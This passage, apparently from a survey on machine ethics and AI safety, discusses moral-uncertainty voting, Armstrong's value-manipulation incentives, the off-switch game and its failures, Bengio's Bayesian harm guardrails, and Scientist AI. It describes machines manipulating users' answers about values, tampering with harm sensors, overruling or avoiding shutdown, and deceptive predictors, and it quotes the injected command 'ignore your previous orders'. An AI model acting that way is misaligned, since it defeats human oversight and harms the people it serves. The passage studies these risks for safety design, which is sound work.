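| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Switch the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
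| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

With equal credences, variance voting selects the switch, a compromise that neither theory ranks first. Ecoffet and Lehman compared it with *Nash voting*, in which a separate learning program represents each theory and uses a fixed budget of votes to get the result that its theory rates highest. Under Nash voting, the trained agent almost never chose the switch. It followed the first choice of the theory with the higher credence, even when the difference in credence was small.

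Nash voting was also insensitive to the stakes in the ordinary trolley problem. Whether two people or many were on the main track, each program used all its votes on its preferred act, so the theory with the higher credence always won. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the programs saved some votes for the second, and the number of people affected the result. Variance voting accounted for the stakes even in a single problem, because it measured each theory's spread across all the situations the agent might meet.

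However, variance voting can change its answer when someone adds an option that no theory recommends. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" act with a value of −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. The agent never chose this act, but adding it often made the agent stop diverting the trolley. The act spread out the utilitarian values so much that, after rescaling, the difference between one death and several was almost zero. In a single choice with five people on the track, utilitarianism would need a credence of about 89% to win, compared with just over 50% without the doomsday act. Someone who wanted the agent to do nothing could therefore get that result by adding such an option.

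Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that a fixed voting rule for such cases must always follow a single theory if it never selects an act when every theory prefers another and never changes its result because of an irrelevant option. Gustafsson adds that his objection to My Favourite Theory also applies to variance normalisation and other methods that avoid comparing theories. These results make a common scale more attractive, even a rough one that the designer has to defend.

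The experiments do not establish where the credences should come from. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the designer sets them or takes them from a survey, and their agents can adopt new ones without retraining. *Accounting for Context* (2026) addresses how to shape such credences. The planner that Kolker and colleagues tested on the insulin dilemma uses no credences, which avoids the exchange rate but leaves a designer no way to enter 70% confidence in a theory.

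### Cake or death

An agent that can learn about values may be able to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately silly agent that assigns 50% credence each to "baking cakes is right" and "causing deaths is right". The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if causing it is right. It can also ask its programmers which is right before acting.

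In *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, van Otterlo (2018) wrote this problem as a short program in a language that combines logic, probabilities and utilities. Baking without asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and killing without asking has one of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because the agent will then do whatever is right. The agent should ask unless the penalty for asking is more than 0.5. In a larger version with seven potential victims, van Otterlo set the penalty at 20, and the best act was to kill without asking.

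Armstrong's agents refuse to ask, even when asking takes no time or effort, because they evaluate the answer wrongly. One agent judges its future acts by its present values, which give cake and death a weight of 0.5 each. If it hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which scores 0.5 under those values. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which score 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from killing at once. The remedy is to judge each future act by the values the agent will hold when it performs the act.

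Even with that remedy, the agent can make a subtler mistake. Suppose it has worked out that its programmers will say "cake", but its credences stay at 50% until they actually say it. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5 by the values it would still have. So the agent avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer. If cakes were the easier thing to make, it would instead try hard to get someone to say "cake".

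Ordinary evidence does not create this incentive. The care robot gave a stroke a probability of 1% before checking for signs. It had a 9.8% chance of finding them and raising the probability to 9.2%, and a 90.2% chance of finding none and lowering it to 0.1%. The average of those two posteriors, weighted by their chances, is exactly 1%. The robot can expect to learn something but cannot expect to move its probability in a particular direction. Armstrong requires the same of values, and calls the condition "conservation of expected ethics":

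E[P(u is correct) after act a] = P(u is correct) now

This condition must hold for every utility function u and every act a. The agent that foresees the answer "cake" violates it, because asking would predictably raise its credence in cake from 50% to 100%. To satisfy the condition, the agent must already be certain of cake.

Requiring that asking leave the agent's average credence unchanged is still not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of the easy product or one of the hard one, and will find out which is which before it acts. Without moral advice, it makes three of the easy product, worth 1.5 on average. If a reliable source will say that the hard product is the right one, asking leads to a single correct item, worth 1. The agent again prefers not to ask, although its credence in cake would average 50% either way. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any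 fact. In this example, if cake is the easy product, the agent's credence in cake must be zero whether or not it asks.

A machine automatically meets these conditions if it treats a person's answer as evidence about values that the machine's own acts cannot change, as van Otterlo's agent does. The danger arises when a designer defines the right values as whatever its users end up saying. A care robot built this way could ask the resident a question when she is tired, or ask her daughter instead because the daughter usually agrees.

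Armstrong doubts that designers can always meet the full condition, and he offers an alternative that compensates the agent for changes in its values. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility under its present values and 3 under the new ones. When the values change, its program subtracts the 3 and adds the 10. The agent therefore expects 10 whether or not the change happens, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening it. But the agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now, and it has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values.

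### Inferring values from behaviour

People often can't state their values precisely, so a machine may have to infer those values from what people do. Card and Good's method for doctors has a fully Bayesian form, in which each possible utility function u is a hypothesis and the machine uses Bayes's rule to update the probability of u as the person acts.

Suppose the care robot offers its resident a sleeping tablet each night. At first, it considers it equally likely that she cares more about sleeping well or about having a clear head in the morning. Because people make mistakes, it assumes that she would refuse the tablet 80% of the time if she preferred a clear head and 20% of the time if she preferred sleep. After one refusal, the probability that she prefers a clear head is 80%, and after three it is about 98%.

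Now suppose she refuses because she wrongly believes she has already taken the tablet. She would then refuse just as often whatever she preferred, so her refusals contain no information about her values, and the probability should stay at 50%. A robot that allows for occasional slips but not for this confusion would become almost certain of her preference without any evidence, and more nights of the same behaviour would make it more confident.

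Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general. Someone who keeps losing at chess might be a poor player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose, and both explanations fit every move. They also showed that preferring simpler explanations does not reliably identify the sensible one. The machine needs assumptions about how people err that come from somewhere other than the behaviour it is trying to explain. The robot's designer could use medical knowledge about memory loss, or have the robot tell the resident that she hasn't had her tablet and offer it again.

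Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, uses Bayes' rule to define whose preferences count. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, but a purely physical description of the world does not list who has preferences or what they are. Oesterheld works with a cellular automaton, a simplified universe of cells that change according to fixed rules, and treats any pattern of cells as a candidate for having preferences. The likelihood of a utility function u is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximise u would have chosen that pattern. The prior gives simpler utility functions more weight.

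Oesterheld defines the welfare of a pattern, such as a person, as the value of the world's history under each possible utility function, weighted by that function's posterior probability. The goal is to maximise the sum over all patterns at all times. This handles some awkward cases well. For example, disorder increases around almost everything, so its increase around a person is hardly evidence that she wants it. Oesterheld presents the definition as not yet usable. It leaves the priors subjective and the comparison between individuals unsolved, and the total may be infinite. It also assumes that people are roughly rational, so it would give too little weight to the wish of a smoker who badly wants to stop but never manages to.

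### Why uncertainty can make a machine defer

Suppose a machine is considering an act that has a value of +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, depending on what its user wants. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the expected value of doing nothing is 0. If the machine first asks a reliable person, who approves the act only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine should therefore ask and accept the answer, and it doesn't need a separate rule of obedience to do so.

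Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors analysed this argument in 2017 as the "off-switch game", in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If the person always chooses correctly and deciding takes no time or effort, letting them decide is never worse for the robot than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad.

In Van Otterlo's fuller example, a robot has to fetch a valuable object from a room that may be on fire. The short route could damage the robot, and the long one could leave the object to burn. The robot doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The short route is worth 5.625 and the long one 5.6. Asking whenever there is a fire is worth 7.675, even after subtracting 0.5 for each question.

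### Where deference breaks down

The argument weakens when people make mistakes or the machine becomes more confident. The next table uses the same values of +10 and −20. In the last column, the machine obeys a person who answers correctly 90% of the time, whether the act is good or bad.

| Probability that the act is good | Act | Ask a perfect judge | Ask a 90% reliable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
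| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

If the machine is 60% sure that an action is good, it should ask anyone who is right more than about 57% of the time. At 95%, it does slightly better by acting without asking. Even if the person said no, the machine's probability would fall only to 68% by Bayes's rule, and it would still act because acting is better than doing nothing above 67%.

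If the machine's 95% is accurate, overruling the person leads to better results on average. Smitha Milli and co-authors showed in 2017 that a robot that infers what a fallible person wants can do better than one that follows every order. The result depends on the robot's model of the person being good, and they suggested that the robot should become more obedient when it finds signs that its model is wrong.

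People may also lack information that the machine has. Andrew Garber and co-authors studied this in a 2025 paper, using a version of the off-switch game where each side can observe things the other cannot. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off. For example, a resident might stop a robot from opening a window because she can't smell the gas it has detected. The robot could tell her about the gas, but Garber and colleagues found that a limited channel for messages can make the machine defer less often.

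The more serious objection is that the machine may be overconfident. Suppose that only 60% of the acts it rates at 95% are in fact good. Acting alone then yields −2 on average, while obeying a person who is right 90% of the time would yield 4.6. The machine cannot detect the error from its own calculation, which still gives 8.5 for acting. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in a machine's model of human values can remove its reason to obey a command to shut down. In the extreme case, a designer leaves the user's real values out of the list of hypotheses, so those values have a prior of zero that no protest from the user can raise.

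A designer can reduce this risk by including many hypotheses about values and reserving some probability for "none of these". She can also test the machine's calibration on decisions that people have reviewed, which works best when the decisions are frequent and minor. Values are harder to check than strokes, because the reviewers may share the mistake that the machine learned from them.

Even with a good prior, a machine loses the uncertainty that makes it defer as it learns more. At 99% confidence, consulting a perfect judge adds only 0.2 to the value of acting, so the machine would stop asking if each question reduced that value by 0.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Supporters of the approach reply that a machine that has learned what people want no longer needs their permission. That is true if it has learned correctly, but a machine that has learned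 the wrong values stops asking at the same level of confidence. Because people's values also change, a designer can preserve some uncertainty by having the machine gradually trust old evidence about them less.

In 2025 Aran Nayebi proposed a way to make a machine obedient without relying on uncertainty. The machine would have several separate utilities in strict order, with deference to people at the top and the task at the bottom, so confidence about the task could never outweigh an instruction to stop. The strict order has the same drawback as other absolute priorities. If the designer treated acting without permission as a failure to defer, the care robot would have to wait for an answer before calling an ambulance, even if a stroke had left its resident unable to speak.

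## Separating the predictor from the agent

One proposed way to keep an overconfident machine from overruling people is to separate predicting harm from proposing acts. One system estimates the probability that an act will cause harm, and a fixed rule blocks the act if that probability is too high. The estimator and the rule together are called a *guardrail*. Any system can propose the acts, even an untrusted AI, because it does not decide which ones go ahead.

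### A veto instead of a ranking

Suppose the care robot proposes to give its resident a sleeping tablet. The guardrail needs a definition of harm, such as "the resident falls during the night", an estimate of its probability, and a limit, such as 1%. It doesn't need a measure of how much she values a good night's sleep, because it can allow several acts without ranking them. An agent that maximises expected utility has to find the best act, so it needs utilities for all of these outcomes.

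Setting the guardrail's limit still involves a value judgement. Suppose a fall reduces utility by 100 units. A maximiser would accept an act that brings a benefit of 1 unit if there is no fall, as long as the probability of a fall is below 1/101, or about 1%. For a benefit of 10 units, it would accept a probability of up to 10/110, or about 9%. A guardrail with a 1% limit treats both acts as if they brought only 1 unit, so it blocks some acts that are worth the risk. In return, nobody can get a dangerous act past it by exaggerating the benefits. The stranger who phones the robot and claims that 10¹⁵ people will die unless it unlocks the front door gains very little, because a guardrail can forbid unlocking the door but can never require it.

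For the same reason, a guardrail cannot make the robot call an ambulance. It can only block acts, so a robot that stands by while someone has a stroke may never trigger it. As with counterfactual harm, the designer has to choose what to compare an act with. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying without an operation and a 6% chance of dying with it. A guardrail that blocks any act with more than a 5% risk of death would forbid the operation, while a guardrail that measures the risk added by operating would allow it. And because the guardrail checks one act at a time, many small permitted risks can add up to a large one.

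### A cautious choice among plausible theories

Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so a guardrail has to rely on estimates that may be too low. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way for a machine to calculate an upper bound on this probability from its own beliefs. They assume that the machine is considering several theories of the world and that one of them is correct, but the machine doesn't know which. Averaging the theories' predictions works badly if the machine gives the correct theory little weight. Using the most pessimistic prediction is safe, but a single very pessimistic theory would then rule out almost every action. They therefore use the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

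Suppose there are three theories about how the new tablet interacts with the resident's other medicines. A nurse has given her the tablet on 30 nights, and she has not fallen. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Prior | Chance of a fall each night | Chance of 30 nights without a fall | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 60% | 0.1% | 97% | 72% |
| Mild interaction | 30% | 1% | 74% | 27.5% |
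| Severe interaction | 10% | 10% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

The probability of a fall tonight, averaged over the theories, is about 0.4%, so a guardrail with a 2% limit would let the robot give the tablet. But if the interaction is severe, the real risk is 10%.

Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. An α of 5% excludes the severe theory, so the guardrail uses a probability of 1% and permits the tablet. An α of 0.4% includes the severe theory, so the guardrail uses 10% and blocks the tablet.

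The guarantee depends on how far evidence can mislead a Bayesian about the truth. Bad luck can lower the posterior of the true theory, but for any number δ between 0 and 1, the chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. This holds because one divided by the posterior is never expected to rise. If a share's price behaved this way, the chance of it ever reaching 20 times what you paid would be at most one in 20. Otherwise, you could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting to sell at that price.

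It follows that if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

and this holds for every act at every time. In the example, suppose the severe theory is true. Its prior is 10%, so an α of 0.4% is small enough for a δ of 5%, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. It would fail, for instance, if the first 33 nights passed without a fall, because the guardrail would then drop the severe theory. The chance of that is about 3%. With an α of 5%, δ would have to be more than 50%, so the guarantee would be worth less than a coin toss.

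Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for observations that are independent and come from a source that never changes. The guardrail can then use the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. Given enough data, that theory never underestimates that probability, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. After the 30 nights, the rule selects the mild theory and permits the tablet, which is a mistake if the interaction is severe.

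### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If the designer had never thought of a severe interaction, the guardrail would never use a figure above 1%, however small α was.

If a machine gives the true theory zero probability, further evidence may not reveal the omission. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a machine gives 50% to the theory that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, 50% to the theory that it does so 30% of the time, and zero to the true theory that the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the machine gives the 70% theory a probability above 99.9%, and whenever tails are ten ahead, it gives the 30% theory the same probability. Both will happen again and again, so the machine's probabilities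 never converge.

Even if the true theory is on the list, the designer can't know its prior probability without knowing which theory is true, so she has to choose α small enough for any theory she would worry about missing. The theorems also require that the theories can be listed one by one, even if the list is endless, and that the machine calculates its posteriors exactly. They assume a definition of harm and a source of evidence about it, both of which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work.

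An agent can corrupt the evidence about harm. Suppose one theory says that harm occurs when the resident falls, and a second says that it occurs when the sensor records a fall. Both fit the data equally well while the sensor works. If an agent disables the sensor, the data will then favour the second theory, under which an unrecorded fall is not harmful. Before the sensor is disabled, a guardrail with a small enough α will probably still have both theories on its plausible list. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

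### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at the start. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so an agent that seeks high payouts tends to choose the more dangerous arms. They ran each guardrail in 10,000 games of up to 25 moves.

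The plausible-theories rule rejected almost every move when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the rule rejected few moves and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10%, since a 10% risk of an explosion on each of 25 moves gives a 93% chance of at least one.

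These results are discouraging for the cautious rule. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so α has to be below about 0.01% for the bound to hold with a probability of 90%, and at values that low the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At the values of α where the rule was useful, the theorem gave almost no guarantee, and the average did about as well as the rule.

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is excessive caution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless acts as harmful. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as the nurse did by giving the tablet. Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory is also much harder than estimating the posterior, and it must be done before every act.

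Their last open problem is errors in the guardrail's risk estimates, which are more dangerous when an agent chooses what to propose. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that tries thousands of plans until one passes will tend to find plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

A guardrail also fails if its predictor has aims of its own, because the predictor could let a dangerous act through by reporting a low probability of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training could produce such aims in two ways. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and developers then reward them for answers that people approve of. The paper's alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability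 that a statement is true. Yoshua Bengio, known for his work on neural networks, is scientific director of LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where most of the team work.

The predictor's training data separates facts from claims. Suppose a neighbour writes online that the sleeping tablets are harmless. A language model learns to produce sentences like the neighbour's. The Scientist AI's data would record that the neighbour wrote this, with the date and place, and the predictor would treat "the tablets are harmless" as a separate statement whose truth is uncertain. If the predictor initially assigns the statement a probability of 50%, and assigns a 90% chance to the neighbour writing this if it were true and 60% if it were false, Bayes's rule raises the statement's probability to 60%. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements enter the data as facts.

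The same treatment applies to a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off. The predictor has to explain why somebody wrote the story and gets no reward for writing one like it. It treats an instruction such as "ignore your previous orders" as a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against people who hide commands in text, but they have not tested it.

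Critics might object that most of what people write outside science consists of claims, so the predictor will rarely see a plain fact about friendship or politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever someone claims X, the training forces the predictor to give X itself a probability. They expect "X is true" to become useful because one fact can explain many people's claims at once, though they present this as an assumption to test. The expectation is plausible for the boiling point of water but less clear for a widely shared mistake, because a common prejudice can also explain many people's claims.

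A moral claim such as "torture is wrong" enters the data as something a person said, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the predictor will arrive at moral truth. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the predictor can estimate whether an act violates a moral principle but has no preference for following it. People therefore still have to decide what counts as harm.

### No reward for the effects of an answer

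The second part of the design is a rule about training. The predictor is scored only on how closely its probabilities match the posterior given a fixed set of data. Its developers may not reward it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its answers. If they scored its forecasts against what happened after release, it could improve its score by making self-fulfilling predictions. A company that kept only the versions its customers liked would also break the rule, even if it never changed the scoring.

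The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing an answer as an intervention, like pulling the lever in the trolley network, so the predictor can estimate what would follow without gaining anything from the outcome.

Bengio and colleagues express the predictor's lack of a stake as a kind of symmetry. For example, suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and forecasting a rise makes a rise more probable. Within limits, any forecast makes itself true, so even a perfectly accurate predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting a probable rise whenever it was below 10 and a probable fall whenever it was above. A predictor that treats up and down alike cannot do this, because any pull towards 10 would have to be matched by an equal pull towards −10. It could still hold the number near 0, which is its own mirror image. The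 symmetry therefore protects only against steering towards outcomes that differ from their mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, and they acknowledge that it is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### How the predictor vetoes its own answers

Before the system releases an answer, separate code queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it.

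The rule in the paper compares odds instead of probabilities:

added risk = log odds(harm if released) − log odds(harm if withheld)

A limit on how much an answer can multiply the odds of harm may block one answer and release another that adds far more expected harm. Suppose the limit allows the odds to double. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies the odds by ten, so it would be blocked. An answer that raises it from 40% to 50% multiplies them by only 1.5, so it would be released. Rounding very small probabilities up to a fixed minimum, as the paper does, could let the first answer through but would not stop the second.

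This guardrail also uses the predictor's overall probability, which averages over theories, rather than the probability from the most pessimistic plausible theory. In the tablet example, it would start from 0.4% instead of 10%. A designer can allow for errors by setting a stricter limit, but the 2024 bound no longer applies.

### Why coordinated deception should be rare

A predictor trained with limited data and computing power will make mistakes, and some patterns of mistakes could be disastrous. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. They consider harms that would require many errors in the same direction, such as a system gradually escaping human control. They then group all possible predictors by their training score, so that each group contains predictors that are about equally far from the honest posterior. If R is the largest share of dangerous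 predictors in any group before training, and training makes them at most C times as common within a group, then at every stage

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

For example, if at most one in a trillion predictors is dangerous and training makes them up to 1,000 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. Whether the bound is reassuring depends on C and R, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

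They expect C to be small because training does not reward harmful effects, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. To show why R should be small, they imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

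The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only an illustration. Errors often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly believes flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one belief. If one predictor in a million had this blind spot, R would be at least one in a million in that group, far more than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues accept in an appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the training score hardly penalises. They reply that a false belief would clash with other evidence and so worsen the score. This reply is less convincing for beliefs about rare disasters, because the data seldom test them.

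A simpler result does not depend on the claim about C. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior and is then as safe as that posterior. This result does not show that the imperfect predictors people could build are safe.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem concerns only a predictor that acts as if it had hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and several predictors influencing one another. They also measure danger by the honest posterior, so if the data contain no sign that a drug is toxic, the posterior won't reflect the danger and the theorem will still hold. The 2024 bound was more ambitious in this respect because it limited the probability of harm under the true theory.

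Even a perfect predictor would need further assumptions. Someone has to check that the total risk from all the released answers stays acceptable. Someone also has to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand a determined optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. They think an imperfect definition is enough here because the predictor is not trying to exploit it. Their argument does not cover an agent whose actions the guardrail screens, because that agent may be trying to exploit the definition.

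They discuss two other objections at length. The first is that a predictor may hold information that it never puts into words. The design requires the predictor to state the intermediate claims behind its answers and give each one a probability, but they concede that this solves only part of the problem. The second is that a system that only predicts will be unable to compete with systems that act. They respond by putting planning and tool use into separate code that people can inspect. This keeps the predictor passive, but the theorem does not cover the safety of the combined system.

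An independent online post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that the approach does not account for the consequences of its own success and would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also considers the method inadequate in theory and practice. The first objection has some merit, because LawZero plans to build agents on top of the predictor. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that a guardrail protects people only if the companies that run AI agents choose to install it.

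### Theorems, experiments and plans

By late 2026 the case for this approach consisted mainly of theorems. The slot machine experiment tested the 2024 rules, but it used only 1,024 theories, and the true one was always among them. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but doesn't give a finished method for meeting them.

LawZero's research page lists conceptual papers and one experimental study. In that study, Fornasiere, Bronzi and co-authors disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could often identify which sentence had been affected. This result bears on whether a model might notice that it is being trained, but it does not test the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and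 only proposes the experiments that would check them. LawZero's public funding of September 2026 may help pay for these experiments.

One proposal is to retrain an existing language model on data that separate facts from claims, then compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. Another is to train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because a search of a few thousand predictors would probably find none whether the dangerous share was one in a million or one in a trillion.
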